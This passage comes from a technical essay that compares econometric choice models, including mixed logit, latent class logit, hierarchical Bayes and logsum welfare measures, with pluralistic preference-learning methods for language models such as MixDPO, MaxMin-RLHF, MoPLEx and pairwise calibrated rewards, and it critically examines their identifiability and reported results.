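1/3 + (2/9) × (mean weight) × *x* + (1/27) × (mean squared weight) × *x*² + …

The slope near zero reveals the mean taste, the curvature reveals its spread, and later terms reveal finer details.

The argument fails for anonymous comparisons of two answers. The expansion is then

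1/2 + (1/4) × (mean weight) × *x* − (1/48) × (mean cubed weight) × *x*³ + …

with no even powers, so the mean squared weight never appears. Suppose half of the annotators put a weight of 3 on humour and half put −3. Every pair splits evenly, whatever the gap, just as it would if nobody cared about humour. With two plain rivals on the screen, the funny answer would win 47 per cent of the time in the divided population and 33 per cent in the indifferent one. Anonymous pairs can therefore identify average tastes under linear utility, but they cannot identify the whole distribution unless the analyst assumes more about its shape.

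*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that when annotators must choose even if they have no preference, the data cannot distinguish forced choices from real disagreement, and a better estimator doesn't help. The paper contrasts such data with data from annotators who are allowed to abstain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise cites Chidambaram and colleagues' case for three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

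Even when the distribution is identified, it may be impractical to estimate. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the errors of the best general estimators shrink like *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of choices and *d* the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Applied economists avoid this by assuming a shape for *g*, so their results depend partly on that shape.

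### Choosing the distribution

A normal distribution always gives some people positive weights and others negative ones. That suits humour, which some people dislike, but it is awkward for cost. If the weight on a dollar has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2 per cent of commuters prefer to pay more. Analysts therefore often use the negative of a lognormal variable for the weight on cost, so that the weight is never positive. But the lognormal has a long tail. If its median is 1 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about one person in a hundred has a weight larger than 10 in magnitude.

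The analyst also has to decide whether to let the weights be correlated, since people who care about accuracy may tend to dislike jokes. Allowing every correlation is easy with three features, because there are only six variances and covariances to estimate. The test of the sign estimator described chatbot answers with 2,880 features, which would require more than four million. McFadden and Train mention an option with fewer parameters, in which a few underlying factors generate all the variation.

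When a person chooses more consistently, all of their weights grow by the same factor, as with the doctors. Differences in consistency therefore make the weights on different features correlated across people, and a mixed logit can represent this only if it allows correlated weights. Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train argued in 2017 that even then, no model of this family can separate the correlation due to scale from the correlation due to tastes that happen to go together. They added that if a model allows only scale to vary, its estimates of scale will also reflect any correlation that has other causes.

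*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) faces the same difficulty in RLHF. It combines one linear reward with a scale that can differ between annotators, and it has to restrict the scale function because otherwise the scale could not be distinguished from the reward gap in the data.

Before fitting any of these models, an analyst can test whether tastes vary. McFadden and Train's test adds an artificial variable to an ordinary logit and checks whether its coefficient differs from zero. If two answers differ by *d* in some feature, and the fitted probability of choosing the one with more of it is *p*, the variable is ½*d*²(1 − 2*p*). Its coefficient approximates the variance of the weight on that feature. The test uses the same expansion as Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO. With anonymous data, a wrong link function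 can also make the coefficient significant.

### MixDPO

The most direct import of mixed logit into language model training comes from Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*. DPO multiplies each pair's log-ratio gap by a fixed *λ*, usually 0.1. MixDPO makes *λ* random and trains its distribution together with the language model:

loss = −average of log E[σ(*λ* × Δ)]

Here Δ is log(*π*/*π*₀) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and E is the average over the distribution of *λ*. Imai and colleagues interpret *λ* as the strength of a preference, so a wide distribution would mean that some people have stronger preferences than others.

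Imai and colleagues tried two distributions, both of which keep *λ* positive. The lognormal version uses 16 random draws per update. They call the resulting gradients unbiased, but only the average of the draws is unbiased, not its logarithm. The gamma version has an exact formula for the average, which they computed from a series of 1,000 terms. The exact formula added about 10 per cent to training time, compared with 2 per cent for the draws.

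The models were Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, both small by current standards. Imai and colleagues trained each on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three data sets: PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Community Alignment had 3,196 annotators before they removed other languages, while HH had about 115. For 425 test prompts per data set, GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the trained model's answer was better than that of the same model before preference training. These are the win rates, with an asterisk for a statistically significant difference from DPO:

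| Data and model | DPO, % | Lognormal, % | Gamma, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6* | 62.3* |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6* |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2* |
| HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9* |

The abstract reports the largest gain on PRISM, 11.2 points for the gamma version with Pythia. Of the twelve comparisons with DPO, three show a significant improvement and two show a significant loss. In one of the three improvements, both models still lost to their own starting points, the DPO model badly and the other narrowly.

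The gain on PRISM is also fragile. In the fuller results in an appendix, DPO itself won 58.7 per cent instead of 51.1, which cuts the gamma version's lead to 5.3 points. The standard error of a win rate near 60 per cent on 425 prompts is about 2.4 points. In the same appendix, a version with a lognormal distribution that Imai and colleagues fixed in advance won 63.5 per cent on PRISM with Pythia, while the version with a trained distribution won 61.0 per cent at the learning rate they recommend. It is therefore hard to attribute the improvement to anything the method learned about people.

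They also measured how much more probable the trained model made the answers people preferred in held-out pairs. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions did at least as well as DPO in every subgroup by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. This measure uses human choices, but it rises whenever a model spreads its probabilities further apart, even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly.

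### A new link function instead of new tastes

Whether MixDPO represents people who disagree depends on what it randomizes, which is *λ*, the multiplier on the reward gap Δ between responses A and B. The chance of choosing A is *G*(Δ), the average of σ(*λ*Δ) over *λ*. When *λ* is positive, each σ(*λ*Δ) rises with Δ and equals ½ at Δ = 0, so *G* does too. The choice probability is therefore still a rising function of a single reward gap, as in DPO, and only the shape of the curve, or link function, is new. Kallus's semiparametric methods already include this link function because they allow any rising curve.

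In the smooth population, 31 per cent of people have a negative weight on humour. MixDPO cannot represent this disagreement because its *λ* is always positive, so everyone prefers the same answer and people differ only in how reliably they choose it. The response with the joke won 51.4 per cent of its comparisons although it was worse on average, and it still gets the higher reward because *G* exceeds one half only for positive gaps. MixDPO also draws a new *λ* for each comparison, so it does not use the fact that the same person made several choices.

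Imai and colleagues concede much of this in their limitations section. They say the method models how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. That makes the paper's claims about pluralism hard to sustain, because PRISM's controversial prompts invite that kind of disagreement.

The new curve may still help because it protects training from careless labels, much as Christiano and colleagues' 10 per cent allowance did. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. A reward gap of 1 then gives a 75 per cent preference for the higher-scoring answer and a gap of 4 gives 94 per cent, whereas a logistic curve that agrees at the smaller gap would give 99 per cent at the larger one. If an annotator picks an answer that the model scores 4 lower, her choice changes the reward gap less than half as much as it would under the logistic curve. But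 this also reduces the influence of a sincere minority on the pairs where the model gives their choices the lowest probability.

Imai and colleagues also suggest that the fitted variance of *λ* measures how much the people in a data set differ. As they expected, it stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment than on HH. But doubling every *λ* and halving every Δ leaves the loss unchanged, and a flexible language model can make that adjustment, so the comparisons don't determine the average *λ*. Doubling every *λ* also quadruples the variance. The fitted mean was lower on HH too, so the lower variance need not mean that annotators there agreed more. Answer length may also contribute to the difference in variance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that variation in length can change a fitted scale even when the strength of preference stays the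 same. Its analysis does not assume that the fitted scale measures annotators' noise.

### Random weights on the features themselves

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) is closer to the economists' model. It gives each person her own weights on shared features of the answers, drawn from an unknown population, and trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few of her choices.

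*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. The weights apply to a few learned directions in a 4,096-dimensional embedding, which resembles the less demanding factor structure in econometrics. The paper's penalty on large deviations has the same effect as assuming that deviations are normally distributed, but it fits each person's deviation directly instead of averaging over the distribution.

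One of their experiments shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its multipliers must be positive. They simulated 60 people with opposing tastes judging the same pool of answers. A model with a single direction and no negative weights predicted 51 per cent of held-out choices, barely better than chance. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy to 89 per cent. The restricted model has the same weakness as MixDPO, because both make everybody's reward a positive multiple of one reward.

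In real data from 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal deviations changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing only the people with the most data did not help, nor did dropping the penalty. The deviations gave no reliable gain on PRISM either. To check that the method could detect differences in taste, Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's real embeddings, and accuracy along the planted direction rose from 54 to about 83 per cent.

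These data sets therefore probably do not contain opposing tastes as strong as the planted ones, at least in a form this embedding captures. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker preferences, or ones the embedding encodes differently, could still exist. Predicting each person's choices is also harder than estimating how much people vary. A couple of hundred choices may be too few to estimate one person's deviation precisely enough to improve predictions, but the choices of 200 people together could still show that the variance is above zero. A mixed logit with the product inside the average estimates that variance directly.

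## Finding groups and fitting individuals

A mixed logit describes how tastes vary across a population, but not which person has which tastes. A developer who wants a separate assistant for each kind of user, or one assistant that adapts to each user, also has to link tastes to people. She can sort annotators into a few groups with shared tastes, or estimate each annotator's tastes from their own choices, supplemented by everyone else's.

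### Latent class logit

A latent class logit assumes that the population consists of a few classes. Class *c* makes up a share *s*(*c*) of the population, and everyone in it has the same taste weights *β*(*c*). The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which class, so the probability of one person's recorded choices is an average over the classes:

P(all her choices) = Σ_c *s*(*c*) × *L*(first choice; *β*(*c*)) × *L*(second choice; *β*(*c*)) × …

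As in a mixed logit, the product stays inside the average.

Wagner Kamakura and Gary Russell brought the latent class model to marketing in 1989, in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*. They used households' purchase records to find segments of shoppers with different favourite brands and different responses to prices. William Greene and David Hensher (2003), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, compared the model with mixed logit, using New Zealand drivers' choices among three types of road for long trips. The latent class model does not require the analyst to choose a shape for the distribution of tastes, but it treats all members of a class as identical. Greene and Hensher found neither model clearly better.

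The analyst can also let the class shares depend on age, income or other recorded characteristics. A developer could then make a reasonable guess about the tastes of a user who has not yet compared any answers.

### One round of expectation-maximization

The usual way to fit a latent class logit is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in general form in 1977. It alternates between guessing who belongs to which class and refitting the classes.

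Suppose there are two classes and one feature, humour. The analyst starts with equal class shares and humour weights of 1 and −1. An annotator judges three pairs of answers, each with one answer a unit funnier than the other, and picks the funnier answer twice.

1. The analyst computes the probability of her choices under each class. It is 0.731² × 0.269 = 0.144 for the first class and 0.269² × 0.731 = 0.053 for the second.
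2. She multiplies each probability by the class's share and divides by the total. The annotator belongs to the first class with probability 0.73 and to the second with probability 0.27. This is the expectation step.
3. She sets each class's new share to the average of these membership probabilities over all annotators. Then she refits each class's weights with an ordinary logit, in which this annotator's three choices count 0.73 each for the first class and 0.27 each for the second. This is the maximization step.

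The third step needs more than one annotator, because a single annotator's two-to-one split would give both classes the same new weight. Suppose a second annotator picks the funnier answer all three times and a third never does. Their probabilities of belonging to the first class are 0.95 and 0.05, so that class's new share is 58 per cent. Its weighted data contain 4.32 choices of the funnier answer and 0.87 of the plainer one, so its new humour weight is log(4.32/0.87), or 1.60. The second class's new weight, calculated the same way, is −1.53.

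The log-likelihood of the nine choices rises from −5.49 to −5.08. In the next round, the first annotator belongs to the first class with probability 0.86. The analyst repeats the steps until the likelihood stops rising, and EM never lowers it. Each maximization step is an ordinary weighted logit, so a developer can use the same procedure with a reward model for each class.

### How many classes, and what goes wrong

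Adding a class always lets the model fit at least as well, so econometricians penalize the extra parameters. A common criterion, which the analyst tries to make as small as possible, is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × log(number of people)

With ten features, a third class adds eleven parameters (ten weights and a share). With 500 annotators, the log-likelihood has to rise by more than 34 to justify the third class under the Bayesian information criterion. The older Akaike criterion requires a rise of more than 11. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test does not work here, because if the third class is unnecessary, its share is zero and its weights could be anything. Analysts also check whether the classes make sense and whether any is tiny.

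These criteria suit models with a handful of weights. If a reward model's last layer has 4,096 features, each new class must produce a rise of about 12,700 to improve BIC, even if only a few of those features matter. A developer would do better to compare models with different numbers of classes on held-out annotators.

EM can also stop at a solution that is only locally best. If both classes start with the same weights, every annotator gets the same membership probabilities, so the refitted weights are also identical across classes and EM never separates them. From other starting points, EM might split annotators by their taste for length when splitting them by humour would fit better. The standard precaution is to run EM from many random starts and keep the best-fitting result.

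The class labels are arbitrary. People who like humour may be class 1 in one run and class 2 in the next, and the model's likelihood is exactly the same either way. An analyst therefore has to match up the classes before averaging their weights over several runs, because otherwise she could mix two groups.

A less obvious failure is that classes can differ in noise instead of taste. If every weight in one class is twice the corresponding weight in another, the first class may only be making fewer mistakes, like the doctors in the earlier example. In 2007, Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed giving the model separate classes for taste and for scale. Without this separation, a developer could end up training one assistant for careful annotators and another for careless ones.

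### MaxMin-RLHF

An early version for language models comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Its core is simple when there are two groups, because the pooled preference share differs from a group's own share by

(1 − the group's size) × (difference between the two groups' shares)

If 20 per cent of annotators prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the rest prefer it with probability 0.3, the pooled share is 0.42. That is 0.48 away from the minority's preference and 0.12 from the majority's. Chakraborty and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the error in the reward, and then on how far the trained model falls short of what each group wants. Few economists would dispute that one reward cannot equal two different ones, but the bound also shows why small, distinctive groups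 lose most.

Their algorithm resembles EM, except that it assigns each annotator wholly to the group whose reward model gives her choices the highest joint probability. This makes little difference when each person makes many choices, but it exaggerates how far the groups differ when each makes only a few. Suppose the true humour weights are 1 and −1, the groups are equal in size, and every annotator judges three pairs. The algorithm then puts 18 per cent of annotators in the wrong group. Even with unlimited annotators, the fitted weights settle at 1.41 and −1.41, because each group contains only people whose recorded choices fit its weights better than the other group's. *The Sign Estimator* tested a grouping algorithm on similarly sparse records.

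After fitting the reward models, the developer trains one language model for everybody. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current model and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

This step compares reward levels between groups, which the choices do not determine. A developer could add 10 to every reward in one group's model without changing any predicted choice, and the algorithm would then treat the other group as worse off. The groups' scales are just as arbitrary. (Whether a developer should favour the worst-off group at all is a question about welfare.)

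The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. Simulated annotators who wanted positive reviews supplied 80 per cent of the data, and annotators who wanted short reviews supplied the rest. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences were compatible, so a compromise could largely satisfy both.

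The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each of the three data sets had two groups that followed different instructions about what to prefer. Training used 60 simulated annotators per data set, and after four rounds the algorithm had sorted all of them into the correct groups. A single reward model for both groups became less accurate for the smaller group as that group shrank. With equal groups, the model's accuracy was 67 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72 per cent for that group and fell to 42 per cent for the other, which is worse than guessing.

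GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. These are the win rates for the two groups in each data set:

| Training | First data set, % | Second data set, % | Third data set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

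The new method has a large advantage over the last row, but the annotators behind the training data were evenly divided, so the middle row is a fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The standard error of a win rate on 50 prompts is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that the grouping itself improved the answers. The method sorted the annotators well, but they were GPT-4 following explicit instructions, which is far more consistent than a person.

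### MoPLEx and the length of a ranking

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, so each group has its own reward for ranking several answers. It uses EM with fractional membership, as econometricians do. But it assigns each ranking to a group separately, which treats panel data as if every ranking came from a different person, even though one annotator may have supplied many.

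The length of each ranking therefore matters. Suppose half of one population ranks four answers ABCD and the other half ranks them BADC, while a second population is split evenly between ABDC and BACD. If each annotator ranks only two or three of the answers, the two populations produce the same data. Telling them apart requires rankings of all four answers, which show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

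Li and colleagues adapt a more general result from a 2016 paper by Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia. If there are *k* groups and each ranking covers *m* answers, some mixtures cannot be told apart when *m* is at most 2*k* − 1. The proof considers reward models in which one answer stands out and all the others tie. The only information in a ranking is then the position of that answer, so each reward model implies a list of *m* frequencies, one for each position. Two mixtures can contain 2*k* reward models between them. When 2*k* is greater than *m*, their lists cannot all be linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Putting the positive weights on one side and the negative ones on the other gives two different mixtures that produce each ranking equally often.

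By this rule, finding two groups requires rankings of at least four answers, and finding twelve requires at least 24. In a simulation with 100,000 rankings, a mixture model fitted to pairs was hardly better than guessing at identifying three or four groups, but one fitted to longer rankings recovered them.

Few annotators would rank 24 answers, so Li and colleagues generate extra answers with the untrained language model and place them all below the answers in the data. They report that more than 81 per cent of the generated answers score below the existing ones. They also prove that extra answers can make the mixture identifiable, but the proof relies on how often the generated answers come first, which never happens in the data they construct. Nobody has judged the generated answers, so they can't supply the missing information about which tastes go together, although they may help each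 reward model recognize poor text.

The researchers tested the method with the small language model Qwen-3-0.6B. In UltraFeedback, the "groups" were four criteria for rating answers, such as helpfulness and honesty, with 3,612 training rankings of four answers each. In Persona, the groups were twelve simulated demographic profiles, with 1,905 training pairs. One baseline, EM-DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, uses EM to find types of annotator and trains a language model for each type. MiCRo is another mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and LiPO fits one reward to whole rankings.

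| Method | UltraFeedback: right group, % | UltraFeedback: right order, % | Persona: right group, % | Persona: right order, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 58.2 | – | 57.7 |
| LiPO | – | 63.3 | – | 57.1 |
| MiCRo | 26.6 | 57.7 | 19.6 | 53.2 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 60.6 | 18.4 | 49.8 |
| EM-DPO | 26.9 | 59.3 | 18.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

Random assignment would pick the right group about 25 per cent of the time in UltraFeedback and 8 per cent in Persona. The abstract gives the average improvement in grouping as 43.7 per cent, but that figure is the gap in percentage points on UltraFeedback alone. On Persona the gap is 37.5 points.

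The method clearly beats the baselines, but longer rankings are probably not the main reason. When the researchers broke the UltraFeedback rankings into pairs and left the rest of the method unchanged, it still ordered 71.6 per cent of pairs correctly. Without the generated answers, it scored 70.7 per cent, even though four-answer rankings are too short to guarantee that four groups are identifiable. By the theorem, some mixtures are indistinguishable, but those in real data may not be among them. Fitting one group instead of four reduced accuracy to 65.5 per cent, so the mixture itself helped.

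MaxMin-RLHF sorted its own simulated annotators perfectly because it used all of each person's choices. It probably did poorly here because the test classifies one ranking at a time. Persona has about 160 training comparisons per profile, which might be plenty for telling the profiles apart if the algorithm knew which comparisons came from the same profile. The test also appears to infer the group from the same ranking that the model must then predict, which a deployed assistant would not have for a new request.

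### Repeated pairs can replace longer rankings

The limit on short rankings does not apply in the same way when the developer knows who made each choice. Suppose annotators fall into two classes, and each annotator judges several pairs that differ by one unit of humour. The developer needs to estimate three numbers: each class's probability of picking the funnier answer, and the share of people in the first class. If everyone judges two pairs, the data contain only two free numbers, because the shares who pick the funnier answer zero, one and two times must add up to 100%. With three pairs each, the data contain three free numbers, which is enough.

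A model with *k* classes has 2*k* − 1 unknowns, so each person has to make at least 2*k* − 1 such choices. Statisticians proved in the 1960s that this number is sufficient. Four classes therefore require seven choices per person, though varying the features from pair to pair can reduce that number. Precise estimates require many more people or choices, because different mixtures may fit almost equally well.

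The count applies when the analyst knows how many classes there are. If tastes could follow any distribution, no fixed number of repetitions of one pair would determine the distribution. This strengthens the case for the three-way feedback that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend. But a developer who already has annotator identifiers may still find it cheaper to ask the same people more questions than to ask for long rankings.

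### Hierarchical Bayes

Classes are too coarse for an assistant that is supposed to adapt to one person. But a user may provide only a few choices, and a separate logit fitted to them can fail completely. If she picks the less humorous answer in all three pairs she sees, the maximum likelihood estimate of her weight on humour is minus infinity.

Marketing researchers solve this problem with hierarchical Bayes. They treat the population's distribution of tastes as a prior for each person and combine it with that person's own choices:

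density of her weights ∝ *g*(*β*) × *L*(first choice; *β*) × *L*(second choice; *β*) × …

Suppose humour weights in the population are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Before a new annotator makes any choices, the best estimate of her weight is 1, and there is a 69 per cent chance that she likes humour. If she then picks the plainer answer in three pairs whose answers differ by one unit of humour, the estimate falls to about −1.6 and the chance to about 8 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same choices would lower the estimate only to about 0.5. The method discounts a person's unusual choices more heavily when people's weights are more alike.

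The analyst has to learn the population distribution from the same data. The usual algorithm starts with a guess and repeats two steps thousands of times:

- For each person, draw a set of weights at random in light of her choices and the current population distribution.
- Draw a new population mean and covariance matrix at random in light of everyone's current weights.

The analyst discards the early rounds and averages the remaining draws. This gives her an estimate for each person, with a measure of its uncertainty, and estimates for the population.

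Greg Allenby and James Ginter (1995), in *Using Extremes to Design Products and Segment Markets*, analysed data that look much like preference data for a reward model. In their study, 946 people compared pairs of hypothetical credit cards with different interest rates, fees and rebates. Each person judged between 13 and 17 pairs, and the model had 14 weights per person. Those choices alone were too few to estimate each person's weights reliably, so the model also used the distribution of weights across the population.

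### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a neural version of this idea. Each user has a hidden vector *z*, and the reward *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*) depends on it as well as on the prompt and the answer. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution *q* over *z*. Training maximizes

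average over *q* of log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen, *z*) − *r*(*x*, rejected, *z*)) − KL(*q*, prior)

summed over users. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution.

The first term favours a *z* that explains the user's choices. The second pulls *q* towards the prior, much as hierarchical Bayes pulls an individual's estimate towards the population mean. The encoder saves time by handling a new user in one pass, without thousands of random draws. Since the reward network can use *z* in any way, tastes do not have to be normally distributed.

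This freedom makes the results harder to interpret, because the entries of *z* have no names. Training can also reach a solution in which the encoder outputs the prior for everyone and the reward does not depend on *z*, so the model has a single reward again. Poddar and colleagues also had to handle the scale of the rewards carefully, since comparisons do not put different users' rewards on a common scale. In their language experiments, the users were simulated and the encoder received a handful of comparisons per user.

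### Rewards built from shared components

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the economists' random coefficients. They write each user's reward as

*r*(user, *x*, *y*) = *a*₁ *f*₁(*x*, *y*) + *a*₂ *f*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *a*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

The components *f* are reward functions that the developer learns from everyone's data, and only the weights *a* differ between people. Once the components are fixed, fitting a new user is a logistic regression with *k* weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Such a model can still represent opposite tastes if two of its components are opposites.

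Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that about ten responses from a user are enough to personalize a model to that user. They tested the method with simulated and real users, and the real users preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, though some of the advantage could come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

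Whether ten comparisons are enough depends on how much people differ. A comparison with a one-unit gap in some component provides at most ¼ of a unit of information about its weight, so ten comparisons leave a standard error of at least 0.63. If the weight has a standard deviation of 2 in the population, the best estimate of a user's weight lies about 91 per cent of the way from the population mean to the estimate from her choices alone. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the figure is only 18 per cent, so the personal model hardly differs from the average one.

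This may explain why personal weights did not improve predictions for the real participants that Eldagla, Rane and colleagues studied. If people differ only slightly along the learned components, even accurate personal weights can improve predictions only a little.

| Method | What it fits for each person | Choices per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes (Allenby and Ginter) | 14 weights on named attributes | 13 to 17 | 946, real |
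| Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues) | A hidden vector | A handful | Simulated |
| Shared components (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Weights on learned rewards | About 10 | Simulated and real |
| Shared components (Eldagla and colleagues) | Deviations from shared weights | Median of 225 | 200, real; no reliable gain |

All these methods assume that a person already has tastes to discover. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, draw on psychological research suggesting that people form their preferences as they think about an unfamiliar problem. Their system shows a person examples of an agent's behaviour and asks her to explain her judgement of each. A language model suggests which features she may be using and others she might consider. A language model then uses this conversation as instructions for judging new behaviour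 on her behalf.

Blair and colleagues tested their method with 30 people, each of whom labelled 50 scenarios. Twenty-one judged whether an agent picking apples in a simple grid world behaved respectfully, and nine decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The personal reward models were 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than similar ones without the reflective conversation. The method also needed fewer examples than neural networks trained on labels. The sample is small, and the tasks are very different from comparing chatbot answers. But if reflection changes what people want, the quick clicks in ordinary preference data may record preferences that people would revise after thinking about them.

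### Matching the split without knowing who chose

Many data sets record several votes on each pair of answers but not who cast them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose fitting a small set of weighted reward functions to these votes. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, functions with a total weight of 0.7 must rank it higher. Halpern and colleagues also doubt that fixed groups describe people well, because preferences change with context and people with the same recorded traits often disagree.

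The developer trains a separate language model on each reward function. She can then show users a range of answers, let them choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt when the developer knows every preference share exactly. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If the developer draws *k* annotators at random and gives their reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error for a pair with a true share of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some set of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical error of 10 percentage points or less.

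They also prove that the developer can remove reward functions that disagree with nearly everyone without losing much calibration. This guarantee is of little use where people disagree a lot. The theorem defines an outlier as a function that disagrees with votes at least twice as often as the best single function, plus an allowance for calibration error. With the threshold at three times the best function's rate, it limits outliers to half of the total weight. In MultiPref, one of their data sets, the average majority on a pair is only 63 per cent, so even the best function disagrees with at least 37 per cent of votes. A function would have to disagree with more than 100 per cent of votes to reach three times that rate, which is impossible.

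To build a set, the researchers train one reward model, find where its predictions miss the observed shares, train the next model on those errors, and readjust the weights. They did this with versions of Llama-3-8B on four data sets, three with human votes and one with votes from other reward models. The data sets averaged between 3.5 and 10 votes per pair. On new prompts, sets of two to four models often had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

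That comparison is fairly easy to win, because it counts a single reward function as a unanimous vote. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, that vote has a squared error of 0.09 at best. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 70 per cent with one reward by treating the split as noise. But that reward would train only one language model, whereas the calibrated set gives the minority's view its own model.

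A calibrated set of models may not contain any model that resembles a real group. The two populations of four-answer rankings illustrate this, since their preference shares match on every pair. Suppose A and C are formal answers, B and D are casual ones, and the real groups rank them ABCD and BADC. One group prefers the formal answer both between A and B and between C and D, while the other prefers the casual answer both times. A set with one model ranking ABDC and another ranking BACD is perfectly calibrated, but each model prefers the formal answer in one of these pairs and the casual answer in the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the true groups. They add that a calibrated set may also misstate which of three or more answers people would choose as best, and that learning this would require rankings or best-of-several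 choices.

Calibration also does not distinguish disagreement from indecision. Although 70 per cent of annotators liked the response with the joke, it won only 51.4 per cent of its comparisons, so a calibrated set would give reward functions that favour it a weight of only 0.514. If nobody cared either way, the set would still divide into two nearly equal groups, and the developer would train one language model to joke and another to avoid jokes, even though users had no preference.

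## Reading welfare from estimated rewards

Economists often use an estimated choice model to work out what a policy is worth to people in money. A reward model has the same formula, so most of the algebra for estimating welfare also applies to it, but preference data usually lack the information needed to interpret the result.

### From the logit to money

A commuter who can take the bus or drive gets the utility of whichever option she picks. The analyst can't see *ε*, so she works with the average of this best utility. With Gumbel noise the average is

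log Σ exp(*V*) + 0.577

where the sum runs over the available options. The first term is the logsum, and 0.577 is the mean of a standard Gumbel draw, which cancels when the analyst compares two situations. If one option improves slightly, the logsum rises by the size of the improvement times the share of people who choose that option.

To turn utility into money, the analyst divides by the marginal utility of income, which is the utility of one extra dollar. Huw Williams derived the logsum as a measure of travellers' benefits in 1977, and Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen connected discrete choice models to the standard theory of consumer surplus in 1981. Consumer surplus is the most that people would pay for what they get, minus what they do pay. The formula is

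change in consumer surplus = (logsum after − logsum before) / marginal utility of income

In the invented bus example, each dollar of cost lowers utility by 0.2 and each minute of travel lowers it by 0.06. Suppose a new bus lane cuts the ride from 40 minutes to 30.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *V* of the bus | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| *V* of the car | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Share taking the bus, % | 62 | 75 |
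| Logsum | −2.33 | −1.91 |

The logsum rises by 0.413, so the bus lane is worth 0.413/0.2, or $2.07 per trip, to the average commuter. Saving ten minutes is worth $3.00. People who already took the bus gain the full $3.00, people who switch gain part of it, and people who still drive gain nothing. The formula assumes that the bus lane leaves the value of an extra dollar unchanged, which is reasonable for a bus trip but less so for a house.

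The calculation also treats *ε* as a real benefit, such as the pleasure of finishing a novel on the bus. If *ε* consisted of mistakes, the right measure would be the average *V* of the options people choose. That average rises by 0.514, so the same bus lane would be worth $2.57, partly because fewer people would drive by mistake. People make the same choices in both cases. An economist can usually defend treating *ε* as a benefit for commuters, but an annotator who skims two long answers probably makes many mistakes.

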